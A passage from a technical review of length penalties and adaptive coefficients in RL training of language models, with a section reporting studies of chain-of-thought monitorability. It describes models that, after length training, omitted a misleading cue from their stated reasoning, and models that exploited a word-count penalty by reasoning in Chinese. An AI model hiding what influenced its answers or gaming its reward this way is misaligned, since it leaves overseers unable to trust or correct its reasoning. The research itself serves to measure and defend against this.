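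Multiplying a graded score by a length factor does not guarantee that a good reply earns clearly more than a bad one. A long, excellent reply earns hardly more than a useless one under the reward in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* if its length factor is close to 0.

Among these experiments, Arora and Zanette's is the closest to PPO. They kept PPO's clipped update and did not rescale advantages, so α kept its meaning throughout training. The value 0.4 does not transfer to other reward scales, because it means 40% of the reward gap between right and wrong answers. A developer with a reward model would have to set the penalty relative to the score differences that matter for the task. The KL penalty is also usually much stronger in RLHF. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, which is 40 times Arora and Zanette's value. If the rewards are on a similar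 scale, the stronger KL penalty should make behaviour change less abruptly with α.

Nohara and colleagues' explanation for the peak at a medium length depends on each problem having one right answer, so it has little bearing on chat. A similar peak may exist there for other reasons, such as padding, but it would be harder to see. On maths problems, a bad coefficient shows up in the accuracy within a few hundred steps. With a learned reward, the shaped score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

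## What changes besides length?

A length penalty reduces the reward for longer responses but does not specify which tokens the policy should cut. On maths problems, a fall in accuracy shows that it cut too much. Other losses are harder to notice. A policy may check its work less, explain its decisions less well or become easier to mislead, and a reward based on correctness and length would not measure these changes directly.

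Arora and Zanette asked their 7B model "How much is 1+1?" before and after training it with their penalty at α = 0.4. The original model reasoned for more than a page before answering 2, using blocks, fingers, a number line and the Peano axioms, and digressing into binary and Boolean algebra. The trained model named the two numbers, added them and stopped. The extra reasoning was unnecessary for this question, but on a harder problem a second method can expose a mistake in the first, and the 7B model lost more accuracy at α = 0.4 than at any other setting.

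The penalty also affects answers to kinds of problem not used in training. Arora and Zanette trained only on maths, but the 7B model's answers to logic puzzles were half as long at α = 0.4 as at α = 0. A developer who tunes α on one kind of task therefore also changes the model's behaviour on tasks they haven't tested.

### Can a reader still predict the model?

People and monitoring software read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to find out how it reached a decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives length penalties as one reason to expect this to get harder, since they encourage models to compress their reasoning, but this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

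Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, put the worry to the test. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition maths problems, with three kinds of length pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts every answer off at a fixed number of tokens during training, so an answer that is still unfinished earns nothing.
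- L1, the method of Aggarwal and Welleck, penalises any departure from a target length stated in the prompt.
- GLP (group length penalty) is a version of the Kimi k1.5 term, which scores length relative to other answers to the same prompt.

Each L1 model ran with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving 15 settings from nine trained models. The experiment compares kinds of pressure and does not sweep α.

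The first test asks whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question and the trained model's answer, then guesses how the trained model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the reasoning for the first question and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-8B before training, the reasoning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%, a gain of 9.5 out of a possible 31.7 points, which gives a score of 29.8%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use this score to measure faithfulness because nobody can directly observe whether written reasoning matches a model's internal computation. The questions came from seven datasets. In most of them the model predicts something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

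The table gives the faithfulness score for each setting, with consistency in brackets. Consistency is the percentage of ten repeated answers to a question that match the model's most common answer.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| GLP | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
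| L1, target 512 | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Eight of those 11 are L1 settings, and settings that share a trained model are not independent evidence. ThinkPrune lowered the score on one of three models and GLP on two.

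Shorter reasoning does not explain the pattern well. GLP cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and the score went up. L1 with a target of 3,000 left Olmo3-7B with reasoning nearly three times as long as Qwen3-8B's, and the score dropped by 18 points. Developers also can't count on restoring the score by raising the target afterwards. Olmo3-7B scored between 20% and 22% at all three targets, and Qwen3-8B did worst at the highest one.

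Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained on the same problems without length pressure, so the maths training itself may have caused part of the change. Arora and Zanette found such an effect in their 7B model, whose answers grew shorter even with α at 0. They traced this to code that averages the loss within each answer, and removing that step nearly eliminated the average reduction in length. ThinkPrune is a rough control in the faithfulness experiment, because it puts no pressure on answers already under the limit. It left two of the three scores unchanged, including Olmo3-7B's, so maths training alone is unlikely to account for the large falls that L1 caused in that model.

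### Less predictable decisions

Much of the lost faithfulness came from the models' decisions rather than their explanations. If a model answers "yes" to the same question 60% of the time, no observer can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however accurately the model explains its reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this limit by calculating how often an observer would be right by always guessing the model's most common answer. For Olmo3-7B, the limit fell from 73.0% before training to 47.1% after L1 training with a target of 3,000.

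Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length. Assuming the reasoning would otherwise have stayed equally useful relative to the ceiling, the lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. The main exception is Qwen3-4B under L1 with targets of 512 and 1,000, where the ceiling explains only about a quarter of the loss and the text itself seems to have become less informative.

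Olmo3-7B's answers to the diabetes questions became less consistent after L1 training. Before training, it answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000, it answered "yes" for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning. Its faithfulness score on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

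That would be a serious change even if nobody read the reasoning. The reward covered only maths, so it did not penalise changes in the model's medical decisions. The drift did not always go the same way, so averages over the seven datasets hide movements in both directions. Qwen3-4B under L1, for example, became more consistent at predicting the outcome of a bank's marketing calls, from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and its faithfulness score there rose by around 20 points.

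Even before the length pressure was applied, reading the model's reasoning on one question made observers two to three points worse at predicting its answer to a second question when the two answers differed. For example, Olmo3-7B answered "no" for one patient and "yes" for another who differed only in having medium instead of low genetic risk. Its reasoning about the first patient set genetic risk aside and based the answer on glucose. All three models that read this reasoning predicted "no" for the second patient, but they predicted "yes" without it. In 10 of the 15 settings, training lowered observers' accuracy in such cases by another three to eight points.

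### Can a monitor still notice an outside influence?

A monitor often needs only to detect when something improper has influenced the answer, rather than predict every decision. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by adding a cue to the prompt and having another model, which saw only the reasoning, judge whether the cue had influenced the answer. Some prompts revealed the user's own opinion, to test whether the model would change its advice to agree with it. Others were medical exam questions with an added sentence claiming that most colleagues, or most diagnoses, supported a particular wrong option.

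The score, which comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, runs from 0 to 1:

(adjusted detection rate) × √(correct all-clears without the cue × correct all-clears with it)

The last two terms are the shares of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. The first term needs the adjustment because some answers would have matched the cue anyway. Suppose the model picks the suggested option 60% of the time with the cue and 30% without it. The cue then accounts for at least half of the matching answers, and a monitor that flags half of them gets the full detection score. This standard is lenient because the monitor may have flagged the wrong half.

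Flattery stayed visible by this measure. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point on the opinion prompts, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The shortest reasoning still began by summarizing the user's profile and tied the advice to it. This takes only one sentence, and the user's views seem relevant when the task is to advise that user.

The medical cues were easier to lose. Most settings lowered the score by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

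Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on how much training has shortened the reasoning relative to the original model, not on its absolute length. The correlation with relative compression was 0.68. They also note that Olmo3-7B trained with L1 scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune scored 0.83 with shorter reasoning. The conclusion is plausible but rests on only three base models. Relative and absolute length rise and fall together within one base model, so only comparisons between base models can separate their effects.

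Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue less often in its reasoning after L1 training with the 512-token target. Among answers that matched the cue, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored it in 40% of cases, up from 6% before training. In one question, a 15-year-old develops muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery, and the cue favours the wrong drug. The original model chose that drug and gave the cue as its reason. The L1 model chose the same drug but gave only clinical reasons.

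Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as confirmation of the answer rather than the basis for it. Its reasoning justified the suggested option on medical grounds and then added that colleagues had correctly identified it. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A test that only checks for a mention of the colleagues would count this reasoning as open about the influence, but a test that checks the stated basis for the answer would not. Faithfulness figures are therefore hard to interpret without their definitions, since two teams could examine the same penalised model and disagree about whether its reasoning had become more or less honest.

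### Easier to mislead

A monitor's score does not show how often the cue works. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured that separately, as the rise in the probability of the suggested answer when the cue is present. On the opinion prompts, this effect changed by less than 0.03 in 22 of 26 comparisons and decreased in the other four, so length pressure did not make the models more sycophantic.

The misleading medical cues had more effect after training on two of the three models.

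| Rise in the probability of the wrong answer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most colleagues" cue, before training | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ThinkPrune | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GLP | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| L1, target 512 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Qwen3-4B was clearly more suggestible with a length target of 512 and almost back to normal at 3,000, which suggests that longer reasoning helped it reject the bad advice. Olmo3-7B, however, was at least as suggestible at 3,000 as at 512. The test used only 150 questions, so small gaps in the table may be noise.

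For Qwen3-4B with a 512-token target, the cue changed more answers, and its influence was disclosed less often in the reasoning. Measuring accuracy on ordinary maths questions would not detect either problem.

All three models are small, and the tests involve single questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to include long tasks in which a model pursues a hidden objective, but in preliminary trials even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete them reliably enough for evaluation.

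### Other ways to be brief

The unit used to measure length also affects what the policy learns. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues that penalized the number of words. The penalty had no consistent effect on how easily a monitor could read the reasoning, but the models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces would find very few. Most of the formulas in PPO and GRPO count tokens instead, which removes this loophole. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), also cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and confirmed this on toy tasks, using a penalty that applied only above a length threshold. The results may differ because of the tasks or the penalties, since each team tried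 only one penalty.

With a learned reward model, a policy can also make up for the reward it loses by writing less if it exploits another trait the model overvalues, such as the excessive caution that Miao and colleagues saw. A developer who watches only length and reward could miss this, because the answers get shorter while the score rises. Shorter answers can also be harder to read, even when their content is the same. Clark and colleagues' policies learned to drop an optional "that", which saves a token but can make it harder to see where a clause begins.

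## How can the coefficient be chosen or adjusted during training?

Developers can fix the length coefficient α before training or use a rule that adjusts it as the policy learns. A fixed value makes runs easy to compare, but a value that suits the policy's early answers can be too high for its later ones. With an adaptive rule, the developer sets a target for length or quality, and the rule raises or lowers α until the policy meets it. The rule also has its own settings, and in published experiments, bad settings have switched the penalty off within a few steps or caused the collapse that the rule was meant to prevent.

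### Turning a target into a coefficient

Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward with an average length of at most B tokens. Lagrange's method for constrained problems replaces the limit with a price, so that training maximises

E[R] − α(E[L]/B − 1)

The coefficient α is now a Lagrange multiplier, and each token costs α/B. After each policy update, a second update changes the multiplier:

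α ← max(0, α + η(L̄/B − 1))

L̄ is the mean length in the latest batch and η is a step size. α rises while answers are over budget and falls while they are under it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that, with a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy still applies at any fixed multiplier. Some value of α therefore meets any achievable target.

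*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds two safeguards. It penalizes only tokens past the budget, so an answer loses α · max(L/B − 1, 0), and it caps α. In the earlier example, the 120-token answer scores 0.6 and the 240-token answer scores 0.9. With a budget of 200, the longer answer loses 0.2α, so the two tie at α = 1.5. The table starts from α = 1.4 with η = 0.5 and assumes a mean length for each batch.

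| Update | Mean length | Change in α | New α | Reward for 120 tokens | Reward for 240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.400 | 0.600 | **0.620** |
| 1 | 260 | +0.150 | 1.550 | **0.600** | 0.590 |
| 2 | 220 | +0.050 | 1.600 | **0.600** | 0.580 |
| 3 | 150 | −0.125 | 1.475 | 0.600 | **0.605** |

α rose again at the second update, although answers were already getting shorter, because the rule responds to the gap between answer length and the target, not to the trend. Answers then fell well below the target before the rule started lowering α.

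A developer who adjusts α automatically still has to choose the step size η, which must be smaller when the policy's length responds more steeply to α. In the KL formula, mean length falls by Var(L)/β per unit of α when α is in reward per token. If each update raises α by η for every token over the target, and the policy reaches its new optimum each time, then near the solution each update multiplies the error in α by 1 − η·Var(L)/β. The error therefore shrinks only if η is below 2β/Var(L). With β = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, that limit is 0.000002, so a batch 50 tokens over target can safely raise α by at most 0.0001.

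The target also controls only the average length. A policy can meet a target of 150 tokens by giving 50-token answers half the time and 250-token answers the other half.

### Targets for length

Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small maths model, with GRPO for 300 steps. Before training, it averaged 51.1% on four benchmarks with 5,176 tokens per answer. After training, it averaged 50.3% with 2,462 tokens under a budget of 2,000 tokens, and 47.1% with 1,643 under a budget of 1,000. Budgets of 1,500 and 1,750 gave results in between, so behaviour changed gradually with the budget.

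Clipping the penalty so that it applied only to length past the budget made a large difference. When the team used the plain linear penalty instead, which keeps rewarding answers for being further under budget, length collapsed early in training and reward fell sharply. That run ended at 47.4% with 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the clipped version at the same budget. Answers probably grew longer again because the rule cut α once they were far too short.

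The ceiling on α is B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest answer allowed. When α is below this ceiling, even the longest correct answer earns more than 0, the most a wrong answer can earn. The team also proves that clipping the cost lowers the best achievable accuracy by at most B/L_max. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000, that bound is 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be informative for this run. The experiments also don't establish the paper's conclusion that the method is insensitive to η. Step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave similar final rewards, but the run at 0.01 also had a lower ceiling on α.

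Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the adaptive rule with a constant α in *LEASH*. Their penalty also starts at the target length, and they clip the shaped reward to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already earns −1, so clipping in effect limits the penalty to correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on four maths competitions, with mean token counts in brackets.

| Model and target | Before training | Constant α | Adaptive α |
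|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1 (15,727) | 31.5 (6,635) | 33.9 (5,873) |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5 (19,553) | 73.5 (15,953) | 74.6 (14,428) |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5 (19,553) | 69.9 (12,072) | 70.1 (12,042) |

The adaptive rule did better than the constant coefficient in the first two rows and made almost no difference in the third. Each constant was the value at which the adaptive run started, 0.1 or 0.2, so a better constant might have done as well. The adaptive runs needed tuning too, since Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.005 in the first two rows and 0.05 in the third.

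The 1.5B run also missed its target. Its multiplier peaked near step 150 and approached zero by step 450, while training answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the length allowed. The penalty applies to each answer over 4,000 tokens, and a policy that keeps nearly all its answers under that length will average much less. The rule also lowers α slowly, by only 0.0025 per step at 2,000 tokens, so a reduction of 0.1 takes 40 steps.

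### Targets for accuracy

A developer who cares more about quality can fix the accuracy and let length fall as far as it will. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, subtract α per token from the reward for correctness and update α with

α ← max(0, α + η(accuracy − reference))

The reference accuracy was 0.62, the model's accuracy on its first training batch, and both η and the starting α were 0.001. DeepScaleR-1.5B's training answers shrank from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, and its accuracy on the test sets fell by less than four points. α rose for about 50 steps, then fell to zero by about step 100 and stayed close to it.

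A run with a fixed penalty looked similar for the first 100 steps, then its answers became shorter and less accurate. It is a weak baseline if it used the same 0.001 per token, because a correct answer then scores below any wrong answer more than 1,000 tokens shorter, and answers began at 5,000 tokens. The comparison shows that such a heavy penalty has to be switched off eventually, but a schedule that did so at step 100 might have worked equally well.

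The choice of reference accuracy strongly affected the outcome. At 0.7, the policy's accuracy was always below the reference, so α fell to zero within 10 steps and answers stayed long. At 0.5, α rose until about step 120, and the policy collapsed. If the accuracy gap closed steadily over those steps, α would have reached about 0.008, eight times its starting value. Even with accuracy ten points below the reference, the rule would then take about 80 steps to remove the penalty.

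One batch is an unreliable basis for such a sensitive setting. Accuracy measured on 64 answers has a standard error of about six percentage points, so 0.62 is only slightly more than one standard error below a reference of 0.7.

Changing the step size η also caused problems. At η = 0.0001, the penalty coefficient α fell too slowly to keep the policy from collapsing. At η = 0.01, α swung sharply, often back to zero, which made responses shorten more slowly but protected accuracy. Su and Cardie suggest setting η equal to the starting α, so that α can reach zero in about 10 steps when accuracy drops by 0.1.

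Lee and colleagues blamed earlier collapses on length signals for wrong answers. Their proposed remedy, ACOER, needs no reference accuracy and gives correct answers a bonus for brevity. At each step, it multiplies the bonus's weight by 1.02, or by 0.95 if average accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps. It measures brevity against a budget of 85% of the running average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens.

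On MATH-500, ACOER shortened answers by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, and scored 88.4%, almost the same as before training. It also kept its accuracy on OlympiadBench, where even the stable run with a fixed bonus had lost 22 points. Accuracy did drop on the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale, from 78.4% to 74.6%. However, the paper reports only one ACOER run, and one of the two fixed-bonus runs was also stable, so ACOER's success could be luck.

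The window and the tolerance are the settings that replace the reference. Accuracy can fall by just under two points every 100 steps without ever triggering a cut, which adds up to almost 20 points over 1,000 steps. Without a cut, the weight grows from its starting value of 0.02 to its ceiling of 0.5 in about 163 steps. The moving budget also does little to limit the penalty, because a smaller budget makes each token count for more. Lee and colleagues used default values throughout and did not test how sensitive the results were to them.

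### Adjusting to difficulty and progress

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, vary the penalty between prompts. Their adaptive length penalty (ALP) takes the share p of 16 sampled answers that are correct and subtracts

α · L · max(p, 1/16)

so tokens cost most on problems the policy reliably solves. With α = 0.0000001, it cut DeepScaleR-1.5B's MATH-500 answers from 2,326 to 646 tokens while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On the hardest 30% of problems the trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times.

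The coefficient α is surprisingly small. With the formula as printed, an answer that fills the 16,384-token window loses at most 0.0016, compared with the 1 point for correctness. GRPO's normalisation probably explains how such a small penalty worked. When all 16 answers to a prompt are correct, normalisation cancels both α and p, because both are the same for every answer. The policy would then be under strong pressure to shorten its answers to easy prompts, whatever their weight. The same would happen on prompts it never solves, which is the opposite of the intention.

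Two results fit this reading. Cutting α tenfold lengthened another 1.5B model's MATH-500 answers only from 679 to 1,063 tokens, and its AIME answers from 2,740 to 2,993. A published model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which uses one α for all prompts, had a hard-to-easy ratio of 4.57. Xiang and colleagues did not train a version without the solve-rate weight, so the weight's contribution is unknown.

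*Not All Tokens Matter* changes the sign of the length term during PPO training with verifiable rewards. It classifies tokens as significant or insignificant and penalises the insignificant ones throughout. For significant tokens in wrong answers, it starts with a length bonus to encourage exploration. The bonus is proportional to k, the slope of recent training accuracy. Once k falls below a threshold, the bonus becomes a penalty that grows with every further step.

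On MATH-500, ordinary PPO scored 81.4% with 2,771 tokens. The schedule alone scored 79.0% with 2,204, the penalty on insignificant tokens alone scored 81.4% with 1,734, and the two together scored 82.2% with 894. So the schedule helped mainly when combined with the penalty on insignificant tokens. Its bonus phase may do little more than delay the later penalty, since accuracy that climbs from 60% to 80% over 100 steps has a slope of only 0.002 per step. The developer has to choose a suitable threshold, number of steps for estimating the slope, and growth rate for the later penalty.

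### When the reward is learned

None of the accuracy rules carries over directly to chat, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong. The mean score from the reward model is the obvious substitute, but it rises with length. In the WebGPT runs by Singhal and colleagues, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers, so a rule that relaxed α whenever half of that gain disappeared would have helped keep the answers padded.

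A length target avoids this problem, since counting tokens needs no judge, but someone must decide how long a good answer should be on average, across prompts that need very different lengths. The *LACONIC* ceiling does not transfer either, because it relies on a fixed gap between right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues leave dialogue and summarisation to future work.

*L3Ms* (2024) described tuning weights by hand as tedious and instead constrained mean length to a range while fine-tuning language models. The mean lengths fell within that range, and the models predicted the task's reference text almost as well as before.

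PPO with learned rewards already uses adaptive multipliers for quantities other than length. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how Safe-RLHF adjusts a multiplier on a learned safety cost and divides by 1 plus the multiplier so that updates do not grow with it. The paper's own method uses a fixed penalty instead.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts a constrained form of PPO by Moskovitz and colleagues. The method first runs PPO without a KL penalty and compares the learned reward with a separate "gold" model to find the point where further optimisation stops helping, then uses multipliers to hold the policy there. The original multipliers reacted slowly and stayed high long after the policy had met the constraint. Su and Cardie's run with a small step size failed for the same reason.

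A developer could find a length budget in a similar way, by plotting an outside judge's scores against mean length during one unpenalised run. The judge would have to be less biased towards length than the reward model, or the budget would allow padding.

Other methods for learned rewards adjust the length term within each group of answers instead of over time. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that its group-relative term cut verbosity by 30% during RLHF without lowering accuracy.

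### A procedure for a sweep

Adaptive rules still require a sweep over their targets and step sizes. For a fixed additive penalty in PPO, the findings so far support the following steps.

1. Measure the reward against length before training. Sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and fit the slope of reward on length within prompts. This slope is the price that removes the linear correlation, and it sets the scale of the sweep. Values from other papers are a poor guide, because the reward per extra token in Singhal and colleagues' runs varied about threefold between datasets. Record the spread of both quantities too, and repeat the measurement on later checkpoints, since the slope can change during training.

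2. Space the values logarithmically around the slope and include zero. For a slope of 0.005 per token, that could mean 0, 0.000625, 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. The run at zero is essential because training alone can change length, as it did for Arora and Zanette. A policy with two habits can switch between them within a 15% change in α, so if two neighbouring values give very different policies, add more values between them.

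3. Hold the KL coefficient and all normalisation fixed. The effect of α on the optimal policy depends on α/β, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found the KL penalty critical to PPO's stability. Keep the order of scaling, clipping and subtracting the same as well, since each order gives α a different meaning.

4. Repeat seeds, especially near any sharp change, because identical runs can diverge as widely as the two in Lee and colleagues' sweep. If a setting collapses half the time, a single run misses the problem half the time, and three runs miss it one time in eight.

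5. Train past the usual stopping point and keep the checkpoints. Su and Cardie's fixed penalty looked safe until about step 100, and most of the collapses in Lee and colleagues' sweep began between steps 600 and 1,000.

6. Compare quality at equal length, using a judge other than the reward model. Plot each checkpoint's score against its mean length, as *ODIN* did for whole runs, but give every method the same number of runs. Where lengths do not overlap, a length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts for the difference, is the next best thing. *GIFT* (2025) relied on one to compare a 7B policy averaging 4,291 tokens with a GRPO policy averaging 2,203. Its method won by 48.8% to 35.3%, but with one set of answers almost twice as long as the other, much of that result rests on the adjustment.
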